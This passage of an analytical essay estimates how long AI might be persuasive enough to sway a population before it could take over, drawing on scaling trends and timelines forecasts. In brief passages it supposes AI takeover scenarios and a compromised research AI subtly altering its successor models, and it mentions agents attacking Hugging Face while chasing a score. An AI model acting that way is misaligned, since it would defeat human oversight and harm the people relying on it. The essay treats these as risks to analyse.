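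The estimate also depends on which models METR counts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that adding unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there was one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace.

A twelvefold uplift for individuals and a doubled pace for the company could both be roughly right, because researchers still have to wait for experiments. Anthropic also found that once engineers produced more code, reviewing it became the new bottleneck. The company's pace is more useful for estimating how long the gap between persuasion and takeover would last.

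*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a review by the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), concludes that nobody knows how much AI is accelerating AI research. One reason is that companies don't systematically report how many of their models' improvements come from AI-generated ideas.

### Choosing problems, dropping dead ends and judging results

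In November, OpenAI asked researchers where the core ideas behind two models had come from. They credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, pre-training researchers described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said that his own idea started working well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

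AI also does little of the planning. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of more than sixty AI research tasks and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 coding sessions, found that people typically decided what to do and Claude decided how to do it. Both findings describe what people choose to delegate, which may be less than AI could do.

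Anthropic tested judgement more directly, using 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. Mythos Preview's suggestion was rated better 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier.

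These were all moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 others, where the researcher had chosen a strong next step, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, the models would make the better choice about 42% of the time, so a researcher who always followed their advice would do worse overall. A researcher who treated it as a second opinion might still avoid some time-consuming mistakes.

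A single next step is also easier than managing a project for six days. In the shadow evaluations, the agents could see the criticism but didn't change their plans. Some members of the team think this was because the agents lacked creativity, while others think they became too attached to their early conclusions.

Anthropic doubts that this weakness will hold AI back for long. It argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, work that Claude already does well. Judgement may also turn out to be another skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, like explaining jokes. AI as Normal Technology predicts quick gains on narrow tasks with checkable results, such as making models run more efficiently, but argues that these are unlikely to lead to broad self-improvement.

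Research judgement and lasting persuasion are both hard to train because the results take a long time to appear. A researcher may need months to find out whether a problem was worth choosing. A takeover would require similar judgement. An AI would have to recognise that a plan was failing and replace it, with no score to guide it and perhaps only one attempt. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were resourceful, but they were pursuing a score.

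Until AI acquires this judgement, self-improvement will depend on people who can slow it down or stop it. AI could still influence its successors before then. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI systems doing research inside a laboratory have access to its most sensitive code, data and models, and that a compromised system could subtly alter those the laboratory builds next.

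## Whether scaling could level off, and what that would do to the gap

While AI research still needs people, AI improves mainly because companies buy more chips and researchers find better ways to use them. KAP's scenario requires this progress to stall at a particular stage. In *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, KAP suggested that language model design might reach a dead end, or that a scaling law might be too costly to get around. In November 2025, KAP thought AI was already close to such a situation. Others had announced a plateau a year earlier.

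### The plateau reports of 2024 and what followed

In late 2024, Bloomberg and The Information reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed with recent large training runs. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (2024) describes the evidence. OpenAI's Orion, meant to succeed GPT-4, improved on earlier models by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Anthropic had promised Claude 3.5 Opus by the end of the year, then deleted the promise from its website. The research firm SemiAnalysis explained Opus's absence differently, saying the model performed as well as its size predicted but Anthropic was using it to improve the cheaper Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of selling it.

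The next year seemed to support the reports. GPT-4.5 disappointed many users in February 2025, and GPT-5 then used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5 had. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) attributes the drop to a shortage of chips and the discovery of ways to improve models that need less compute. If GPT-5 had followed the old trend, training it would have taken about 10^27 operations. An Epoch AI analyst estimated that this would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months.

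In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures that help settle what happened. *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%.

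Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. It began to fall again with GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested on a small amount of data.

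If the figures are sound, the plateau reports were roughly right about OpenAI's pre-training but missed that AI was still improving in other ways. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3. The two models had about the same pre-training loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the ECI, a capability index, and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and developers reward its successes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a 22-point gain on the ECI is equivalent to using about 30 times as much compute.

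Scores on hard mathematics rose even more. The best score on Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. Scores on this benchmark can hardly rise further, but only because few of its problems are still hard for the best models.

The ECI has no fixed maximum, so it is a better place to look for a plateau. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it has been close to linear in the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude. Little public data exists on the training compute of models released since 2024, so a recent bend could be hard to see. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's new figures as evidence against a bend in pre-training too.

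The episode is a reason to doubt that the interval between persuasion and takeover will be long. One source of progress stalled for almost three years, but AI still improved rapidly because developers found another.

### What could slow scaling in future

Some prominent researchers still think the present approach will fail. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, who doesn't expect scaled-up language models to reach human-level AI, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who thinks the field has returned to an "age of research". The article finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, but a Stanford report covered in Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026) concludes that scaling is hitting limits. In Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* (2026), Yoshua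 Bengio calls a wall a "clear possibility" but an unlikely one.

AI developers may run out of money for scaling before they run out of ideas. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) assume that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, spending on the largest training run must grow about 3.2-fold a year. A run that costs $1 billion today would cost over $100 billion in four years and about as much as the world's entire annual output in ten. Growth at this rate therefore has to end, probably well before then.

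How soon scaling levels off depends on whether investors believe the spending will pay off. Morgan Stanley projected that data-centre construction would reach $2.9 trillion by 2028, according to Landymore. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years.

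Power and permission to build are more immediate constraints. Local opposition has led developers to cancel $85 billion worth of American data-centre projects in three years. That is small compared with Morgan Stanley's figure, but a data centre that opens two years late can delay a training run even if funding is available.

It is harder to judge whether a shortage of data will limit scaling. Google DeepMind researchers, whose work Clark summarises in *Import AI 462*, warn that further scaling may exhaust supplies of energy and data. Others think data will not limit scaling, because most algorithmic progress has let models learn more from the same text. A model may also master nearly everything it needs to predict human writing, after which more of the same training would teach it little. Reinforcement learning could get around this limit, since a model can generate new experience by attempting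 tasks.

A flattening loss curve would not prove that AI had reached such a limit. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki lists this among the problems with his measure. Part of any text is unpredictable, so loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. He expects progress to look slower as models approach that floor, even as each small improvement in loss brings a larger gain in intelligence.

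Nobody outside the AI companies knows how long reinforcement learning can keep producing gains like those between GPT-4o and o3, because they have mostly not published its scaling laws. The gains from letting a model think for longer seem limited. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that extra thinking increases a model's METR time horizon with sharply diminishing returns. That evidence dates from 2025, and newer models may make better use of extra thinking time.

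Developers or governments could also create a plateau on purpose. Pachocki proposes that companies agree not to train models below a certain loss until they can monitor AI better. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think this would help, but less than other ways of slowing down. They point out that companies could game the limit. For example, an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly, so it might stay within the limit.

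According to Lorica, Anthropic was also concerned that a limit on pre-training would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning and give them time to find better training methods. A limit set at GPT-4o's loss would have permitted o3, which shows how much companies could still gain from reinforcement learning.

### How much longer a gap would take to cross

Suppose that each year training compute grows 4.5-fold, in the middle of the range Cunningham and colleagues cite, and algorithms become three times as efficient. If each 2.7-fold increase (strictly, a factor of *e*) in either adds 6.5 ECI points, compute adds 6.5 × ln(4.5) ≈ 9.8 points a year and algorithms add 6.5 × ln(3) ≈ 7.1. The total of 16.9 is a little higher than the 14 points a year Epoch AI measured.

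If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, only the 7.1 points from algorithms would remain, and any gap would take about 2.4 times as long to cross. The table applies this to the two invented gaps used earlier. Its last row assumes that algorithms also improve more slowly.

| Growth in compute per year | Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | 7-point gap | 28-point gap |
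|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 3-fold | 5 months | 1 year 8 months |
| 2.1-fold | 3-fold | 7 months | 2 years 4 months |
| None | 3-fold | 1 year | 3 years 11 months |
| None | 1.5-fold | 2 years 8 months | 10 years 7 months |

If compute stopped growing entirely but algorithms kept improving at the same pace, the smaller gap would take only seven months longer to close. A plateau could keep AI between persuasion and takeover for a decade only if it also affected algorithms or if the gap were large.

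### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Some evidence suggests that a levelling-off in scaling would affect algorithmic progress. An earlier study estimated that such progress made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where this gain came from. They removed improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding others that they knew only from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

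Most of the missing gain appears to depend on scale. The researchers compared transformers, the design behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older design. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly low standard of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The researchers extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute and estimated that algorithmic changes had multiplied efficiency by 3,360 in total. The switch to transformers and a better way of dividing compute between model size and data, which both become more valuable with scale, accounted for a factor of about 1,300, or 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The remaining changes accounted for a factor of only about 2.6.

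Some of what looks like steady invention may therefore result from growing compute. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of developers who train a series of ever larger transformers, all with the same improvement, which doubles efficiency at every size. The series seems to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with an LSTM, but nothing after the first doubling when compared with an ordinary transformer.

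The study extrapolates far beyond its largest models, which had 29 million adjustable numbers, a tiny fraction of what leading models have. It also ends in 2023, before reinforcement learning became important. Nor is the 88% the share of progress that a freeze on compute would eliminate. If someone discovered as large an improvement as the transformer during the freeze, developers would still benefit from it at the scale they had already reached. They would lose the extra benefit from growing compute, and they might miss some discoveries because a method that works well at large scale can look unimpressive in a small test.

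An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues gives an extreme version of the problem, in which capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and compute. Once quality exceeds compute, better algorithms don't raise capability until compute grows, even if an AI does all its own research.

They also explain why the future might differ. Researchers may have found algorithms that need scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute were fixed, they would have a reason to look for methods that use it better, as university laboratories already do. The last row of the table is therefore pessimistic. It assumes the 1.5-fold annual improvement that Cunningham and colleagues attribute to small-scale training, and progress at a fixed but very large scale could be faster.

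### Task length under slower compute growth

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model a system's time horizon as depending on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which improves only through experiments that use compute. Since the horizon and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, they infer that the two growth rates are proportional. If compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon. If compute stops growing, algorithmic progress gradually slows towards zero too, so a halt has a more severe effect than in the ECI example, where algorithmic progress continues at 7.1 points a year.

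They tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but use nearly the same algorithms. Within a family, ten times the compute multiplied the horizon by about 2.8. This relationship was fairly regular over four orders of magnitude of compute, though it seemed to weaken at the top of that range.

OpenAI's projections, which Whitfill and colleagues took from a 2025 news report, show its compute growth slowing from about 2028. On that path, AI would succeed at month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 if compute growth stayed on trend. For an 80% success rate, the delay was seven years. Harder tasks are delayed more because more of the progress they require happens after compute growth slows. If returns to compute weaken at high levels of compute, even week-long tasks would be delayed by seven years rather than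 two.

The dates now look too late, although the reasoning may still hold. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings beyond the 16 hours that Mythos Preview had reached by April 2026. At the recent pace of one doubling every 131 days, AI could complete month-long tasks by the middle of 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. A slowdown in 2028 can delay takeover only if takeover needs abilities that AI still lacks by then.

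The model also rules out self-sustaining software improvement by assumption, because its only input to research is compute for experiments. When the researchers added human labour, but not AI labour, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, expected greater investment in algorithms to make up for part of any compute shortage. It also expected AI to automate much of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, and they may already be that long.

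### Whether persuasion would stall as well

The gap would not open if scaling leveled off before AI could sway a population, and a plateau that began after AI could take over would be too late to affect it.

Chatbots would probably remain persuasive in conversation if scaling leveled off. Larger models are only slightly more persuasive, and much of the effect comes from how quickly chatbots write, which a plateau would not change. Their influence could even grow, because companies could make existing models cheaper and build them into more products, so that more people talked to them for longer.

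This is less clear for the kinds of persuasion that nobody has tested. If an AI can sway a population only as a trusted adviser that is right about nearly everything, as Rushing describes, a plateau might prevent both persuasion and takeover. Further scaling could also produce a sudden jump in persuasion. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects new abilities to emerge when loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

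Progress could also stall in some abilities and continue in others. If pre-training levelled off but reinforcement learning still worked, AI would keep improving at tasks that a computer can check, including much of hacking. AI became much better at mathematics and programming while OpenAI's pre-training loss was almost flat. This kind of plateau would narrow the gap by advancing abilities useful for takeover, which is the opposite of what KAP requires.

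Bengio warned that if AI progress hit a wall, it could cause a financial crash, because investors have bet trillions on continued progress. KAP argues that a company might then excuse almost anything its AI did to keep users engaged by saying that the whole economy depended on it. A crash could also bankrupt the companies that run the most persuasive systems, or make governments more willing to regulate them.

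### Whether an expensive scaling law would leave one AI ahead

KAP also relies on a scaling law with steep compute requirements to keep one AI well ahead of its rivals, but has mistakenly described such a law as one in which task length is exponential in compute. If that were true, a little more compute would allow much longer tasks, and rivals could catch up easily. For the argument to work, the compute required must grow exponentially with task length, so that task length grows only with the logarithm of compute.

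The pattern that Whitfill and colleagues found implies that a 30-day task would need about 1,800 times the compute of a one-day task. A company whose compute grew 4.5-fold annually could reach that in about five years, even without better algorithms. If each extra day of task length instead required ten times as much compute, a 30-day task would need 10^29 times the compute of a one-day task, which nobody could afford.

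If longer tasks required more compute than the measured law predicts, the leader's advantage would also be smaller. A company with ten times its rival's compute could manage tasks 2.8 times as long under the measured law, but only one day longer under the exponential law. For its AI to be the only one able to take over, the ability required would then have to fall within that extra day.

Rivals also catch up as technology improves. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* assumes that hardware provides 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year and that algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient. At those rates, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute and a fixed budget would match the leader's present system in about 20 months. If the rival's spending also grew 3.57-fold a year, the rate assumed for leading companies, it would take about 10 months. But if better algorithms stayed secret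 and only hardware improved, the rival with a fixed budget would need nearly seven years. Algorithms that give smaller gains to companies with less compute would also help the leader.

Whether the leading company kept its lead after a plateau would depend on the cause. If AI progress stalled because everyone had run out of useful data or ideas, rivals would reach the same limit and the lead would disappear. The lead could last if progress stalled because only one company could afford the next step and the others could neither copy its methods nor buy better chips.

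Fogelson and colleagues show mathematically that the answer also depends on how one measures ability. They compare a leader whose investment grows exponentially with a developer whose budget stays fixed but who benefits from better hardware and algorithms. On any measure with a maximum, such as the share of exam questions a model gets right, the gap between them eventually shrinks to zero. On a measure with no maximum, such as task length, a gap remains unless performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Task length that grew with the logarithm of compute would grow faster than that, so KAP's leader could stay ahead for as long as it kept outspending the rest.

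An AI that stays ahead on a scale with no upper limit may still not be the only one able to take over. If takeover requires a fixed level of ability, others will reach that level later. The leader benefits from its lead only if it acts before then, or if the required level rises because defenders also have better AI.

The leads observed so far have lasted only months. Fogelson and colleagues note that cheaper open models have often matched expensive ones in less than a year. On the ECI, the best Chinese models were about four months behind in mid-2026, although the index may understate the difference. Public comparisons also leave out unreleased systems, such as an internal OpenAI model that, in the company's figures, has a clearly lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra. A lead of several months might be enough for a rapid takeover, but it leaves very little time to change a nation's values.

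Fogelson and colleagues mention persuasiveness as an ability that may or may not have a maximum. If it has none, a few rich companies will probably control the most persuasive AIs. But in the persuasion experiments, a model's size made only a modest difference. On that evidence, many developers will probably have persuasive AIs, and one that tried to win over the public would face rivals nearly as persuasive as itself.

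## Forecasts of how long the interval would last

Most forecasts of AI progress give no date for takeover, and none of the main ones gives a date for population-scale persuasion. Forecasters do estimate when AI will be able to do all AI research, and how soon afterwards it will outperform people at nearly every other intellectual task. These estimates bear on when the interval would end. The most detailed come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo. It is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which an intelligence explosion happens in 2027.

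### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates research at a leading AI company and marks progress with a series of milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | All of the company's coding, without human programmers |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | All of its AI research, with judgement as good as the best human researcher's |
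| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually every cognitive task, at least as well as top experts |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Beat the best humans by twice the margin by which they beat the median professional |

Forecasters call the time from AC or SAR to superintelligence "takeoff", which is a different thing from takeover.

Each run of the simulation starts with guesses about things such as how fast compute will grow and how quickly ideas get harder to find. It then follows the feedback loop between AI capability and research, whose inputs are compute, human researchers and AI coders. The forecasters run the simulation many times with different guesses and report the spread of dates.

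Until AC arrives, most of the speed-up comes from coding. After that, faster coding helps less and less because the company has limited compute for experiments. Progress then depends on research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Takeoff is fast if taste improves more quickly than ideas get harder to find.

Under the project's central estimates from December 2025, each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20% longer than the one before if taste were the only thing improving. But the doublings got shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shortened at least as fast as the project had assumed for *AI 2027*, where each took about 70% as long as the last. If the first doubling took four months, five doublings (a 32-fold speed-up) would take about 11 months at the *AI 2027* rate and about 30 months at the central one, though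 growing compute would shorten both.

Only some of the model's inputs come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo doesn't put much trust in its forecast of the date of AC, and he trusts its takeoff forecast even less.

### Three ways of dating the Automated Coder

The model's date for AC depends on how capable an AI must be to replace every programmer. The project originally estimated this from METR's time horizon, but nobody knows what task length would be enough. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the required length from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, this change moves AC about six months earlier. The shape of the trend matters even more. Kokotajlo assumes that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. With steady doubling, his December 2025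 settings put AC in 2034, five years later than under his assumption.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two more of these methods, which it calls anchors. One extrapolates the leading company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The other, which the project prefers, extrapolates coding uplift.

A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1, the extra output that AI provides, doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at AC. The extra output must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. If the count starts in August 2026, AC would arrive in May 2028. The project also derived a doubling time of 3.5 months from surveys of Anthropic's staff. At that rate, AC would arrive after about 15 months, in November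 2027.

The table varies these inputs. METR's measurements suggested that the present uplift could be 1.2 or less, an Anthropic survey put it at 4, and the full AI Futures Model requires an uplift of 32 in its median case.

| Present uplift | Uplift at AC | Wait if the extra output doubles every 5 months | Wait if it doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 20 | 33 months | 23 months |
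| 2 | 20 | 21 months | 15 months |
| 2 | 32 | 25 months | 17 months |
| 4 | 20 | 13 months | 9 months |

Disagreement about today's uplift therefore matters more than disagreement about how much uplift AC requires.

In the AI Futures Project's comment section, a reader objected that an AI could make programmers enormously productive and still achieve nothing without them. The reply was that AI is taking over coding gradually, so the productivity gain is a fair guide to how much of the work remains. This is reasonable while the remaining work resembles what AI already does, but less so if the last few tasks are different in kind.

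All three anchors gave similar dates for AC, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have favoured values that fitted their existing views. Readers also doubted the revenue anchor, because pilot projects and supplier-financed deals could raise revenue without any gain in capability, and competition could hold revenue down while capability rises.

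### The spacing between milestones

For the capability gap, the time between milestones matters more than the date of any one. The December 2025 model's representative dates for AC and superintelligence are a little over three years apart, at May 2031 and July 2034, according to *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026), a Japanese trade-press article. Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, gave a 30% chance that the step from AC to superintelligence would take less than a year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. Both figures are higher than the model's own, mainly because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip design and production.

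Lifland's median forecasts in January 2026 were early 2032 for AC and January 2035 for TED-AI. By April he had moved both one and a half to two years earlier, so they were still about three years apart.

Kokotajlo expected a much shorter step. According to figures that a reader of the August update quoted from the project's website, his median for AC was October 2027 with the uplift anchor, and his overall median for TED-AI was November 2028. These medians are 13 months apart, but the 80% range for AC alone ran from November 2026 to May 2031. The same reader noticed that Kokotajlo's median for SAR was a month later than his median for TED-AI, although an AI that can do every cognitive task can presumably do AI research. Small inconsistencies like this are not surprising, because the forecasters adjust the model's results by hand, but they are a reason not to read much into a gap of a few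 months.

The August update also made the model simulate the training runs a company must complete before it can benefit from a new algorithm. Earlier versions let the company benefit immediately. The change made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model's forecasts.

Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, suspected that the model left out other unavoidable delays, and therefore set a minimum of six months between AC and TED-AI in a quarter of the simulations. Halstead also set a maximum of two, five or ten years in three quarters of the simulations, because AI might speed up chip production. These limits are guesses, but they rule out few of the intervals that would matter for KAP's scenario.

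### The revision of November 2026

The August forecasts were out of date in less than three months. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the pace of AI R&D at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI by itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by then.

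Using several methods, all the forecasters now expect SAR to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, which implies that it could follow SAR within months.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Simulations that match METR's estimate for November 2026 | February 2027 |
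| Recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of these methods rely on recent data from one company. The earliest date has the least support. Lifland and colleagues got it by discarding every simulation in which AI had not accelerated progress about 1.7-fold by November. This was the correct way to update the model if its structure was right and reality was following one of its rarer paths, but if the structure was wrong, the few simulations that matched are no more trustworthy than the rest. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake and reached no firm conclusion.

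A lower estimate from METR would have removed much of the surprise. METR thought a total acceleration of only 1.3-fold was plausible. If AI accounted for 80% of the increase, its contribution would be 1.24-fold, which is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Mowshowitz says the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year. METR also wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from publication was open to more than one interpretation.

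Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028.

The strongest evidence for a later date comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which extends his comparison of benchmarks with real research to internal data from Google as well as OpenAI. Between June and October 2026, the length of the tasks that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark would predict.

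This is compatible with METR's finding, but SAR is by definition an AI that no longer needs human researchers. Naam's data are therefore more relevant to that milestone, and METR's to how fast models are improving before then.

### A model with eight parameters

Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, February 2026) presents a model with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It assumes that no research task can substitute for another, so automating a fraction *f* of the tasks multiplies what people get done by 1/(1 − *f*).

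The fraction depends on effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency:

*f* = σ(*v* × ln(effective compute / *E*))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly automation rises. The curve never reaches 1, so some tasks are always left for people.

Kwa estimated that *f* was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, and that raising it from 50% to 73% would take between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. With values in the middle of these ranges, 99% automation requires about two million times the effective compute of January 2026. Compute was growing 2.6-fold a year and efficiency fivefold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that rate, a two-million-fold increase would take five to six years, ending in the second half of 2031. The model's median is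 2032 because it also allows for ideas getting harder to find and for slower growth in compute and staff after 2029.

Kwa made several assumptions that favour later dates but still concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. His model leaves out the effects of superhuman research taste, so it doesn't cover takeoff.

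It also casts doubt on the simple uplift calculation. In Kwa's model, a 20-fold uplift corresponds to 95% automation, so people would still be doing 5% of the tasks when coding counts as fully automated under Kokotajlo's method. If those tasks are essential and hard to automate, a company might stay at that stage for some time.

### Surveys, and how earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts from broader surveys are much later. LEAP is a recurring survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that the experts' median date was 2050. They were forecasting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be years after someone builds it.

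Wording strongly affects such answers. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that can do every job. The two descriptions are so similar that the 69-year difference suggests many respondents hadn't thought much about either.

Recent AI progress favours forecasters who give earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. The progress they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

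The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. If that goal slipped by the same proportion, measured from December 2026, OpenAI would reach it between March 2028 and September 2030. But the test covers only 18 months, during which progress sped up, so anyone who habitually predicts fast progress would have scored well.

*AI 2027* offers a more specific test because it described events in detail. It was never the whole team's central forecast. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of its authors on Astral Codex Ten, described it as closer to an 80th-percentile fast scenario and noted that Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in August it raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 75% of the scenario's speed, AC would arrive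 in mid-2027.

The individual measures behind the overall grade varied widely. In August, AI's uplift to research, the measure that matters most for self-improvement, was much further behind the scenario than most other measures. China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and the survey the project used to track public attention to AI showed no rise. Three months later, after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues put AI's acceleration of research five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large change in three months probably reflects poor measurement as well as real progress.

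The team has moved its dates by years in both directions. The December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, mainly because the forecasters improved their method, not because AI progress had fallen short of their expectations. They had not accounted for software improvements getting harder to find or for the compute that experiments need, and a bug had exaggerated how much AI would help before it could do all the coding. Over the next 11 months, they moved their dates earlier three times. Lifland's date for AC moved by at least four years in that period, more than the three years Lifland had expected between AC and TED-AI.

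### From milestones to the length of the interval

None of these models includes persuasion, so they provide no estimate of when the interval would start. In the persuasion trials, AI out-argued experts in short conversations. If that level of persuasiveness is enough to sway a population, the interval had begun by November 2025. If only a trusted adviser of the kind Rushing describes could sway a population, AI may not become persuasive enough until it can also automate research, perhaps in 2027 or later.

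The next table combines the November 2025 start and an assumed start in June 2027 with several forecasts.

| Milestone taken as the end | Forecast date | Interval from November 2025 | Interval from June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TED-AI, if it arrives just before 2028 | December 2027 | 2 years | 6 months |
| TED-AI, Kokotajlo's August median | November 2028 | 3 years | 1 year 5 months |
| 99% automation of AI research, Kwa | Late 2032 | 7 years | 5 years 5 months |
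| AGI, LEAP experts' median | 2050 | 24 years | 23 years |

No milestone in the table is a takeover, which could come before TED-AI or years after it.

A few people give timeframes for the loss of human control. In November, Lifland expressed serious worry that it could happen within 3 to 12 months. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months at the current pace. Neither claim means that takeover is likely by then.

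### Deliberate delay

Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that companies go as fast as they technically can. Anthropic has begun to go slightly slower. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly better model to improve its successors. As a first step, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks and is trying out a 14-day waiting period.

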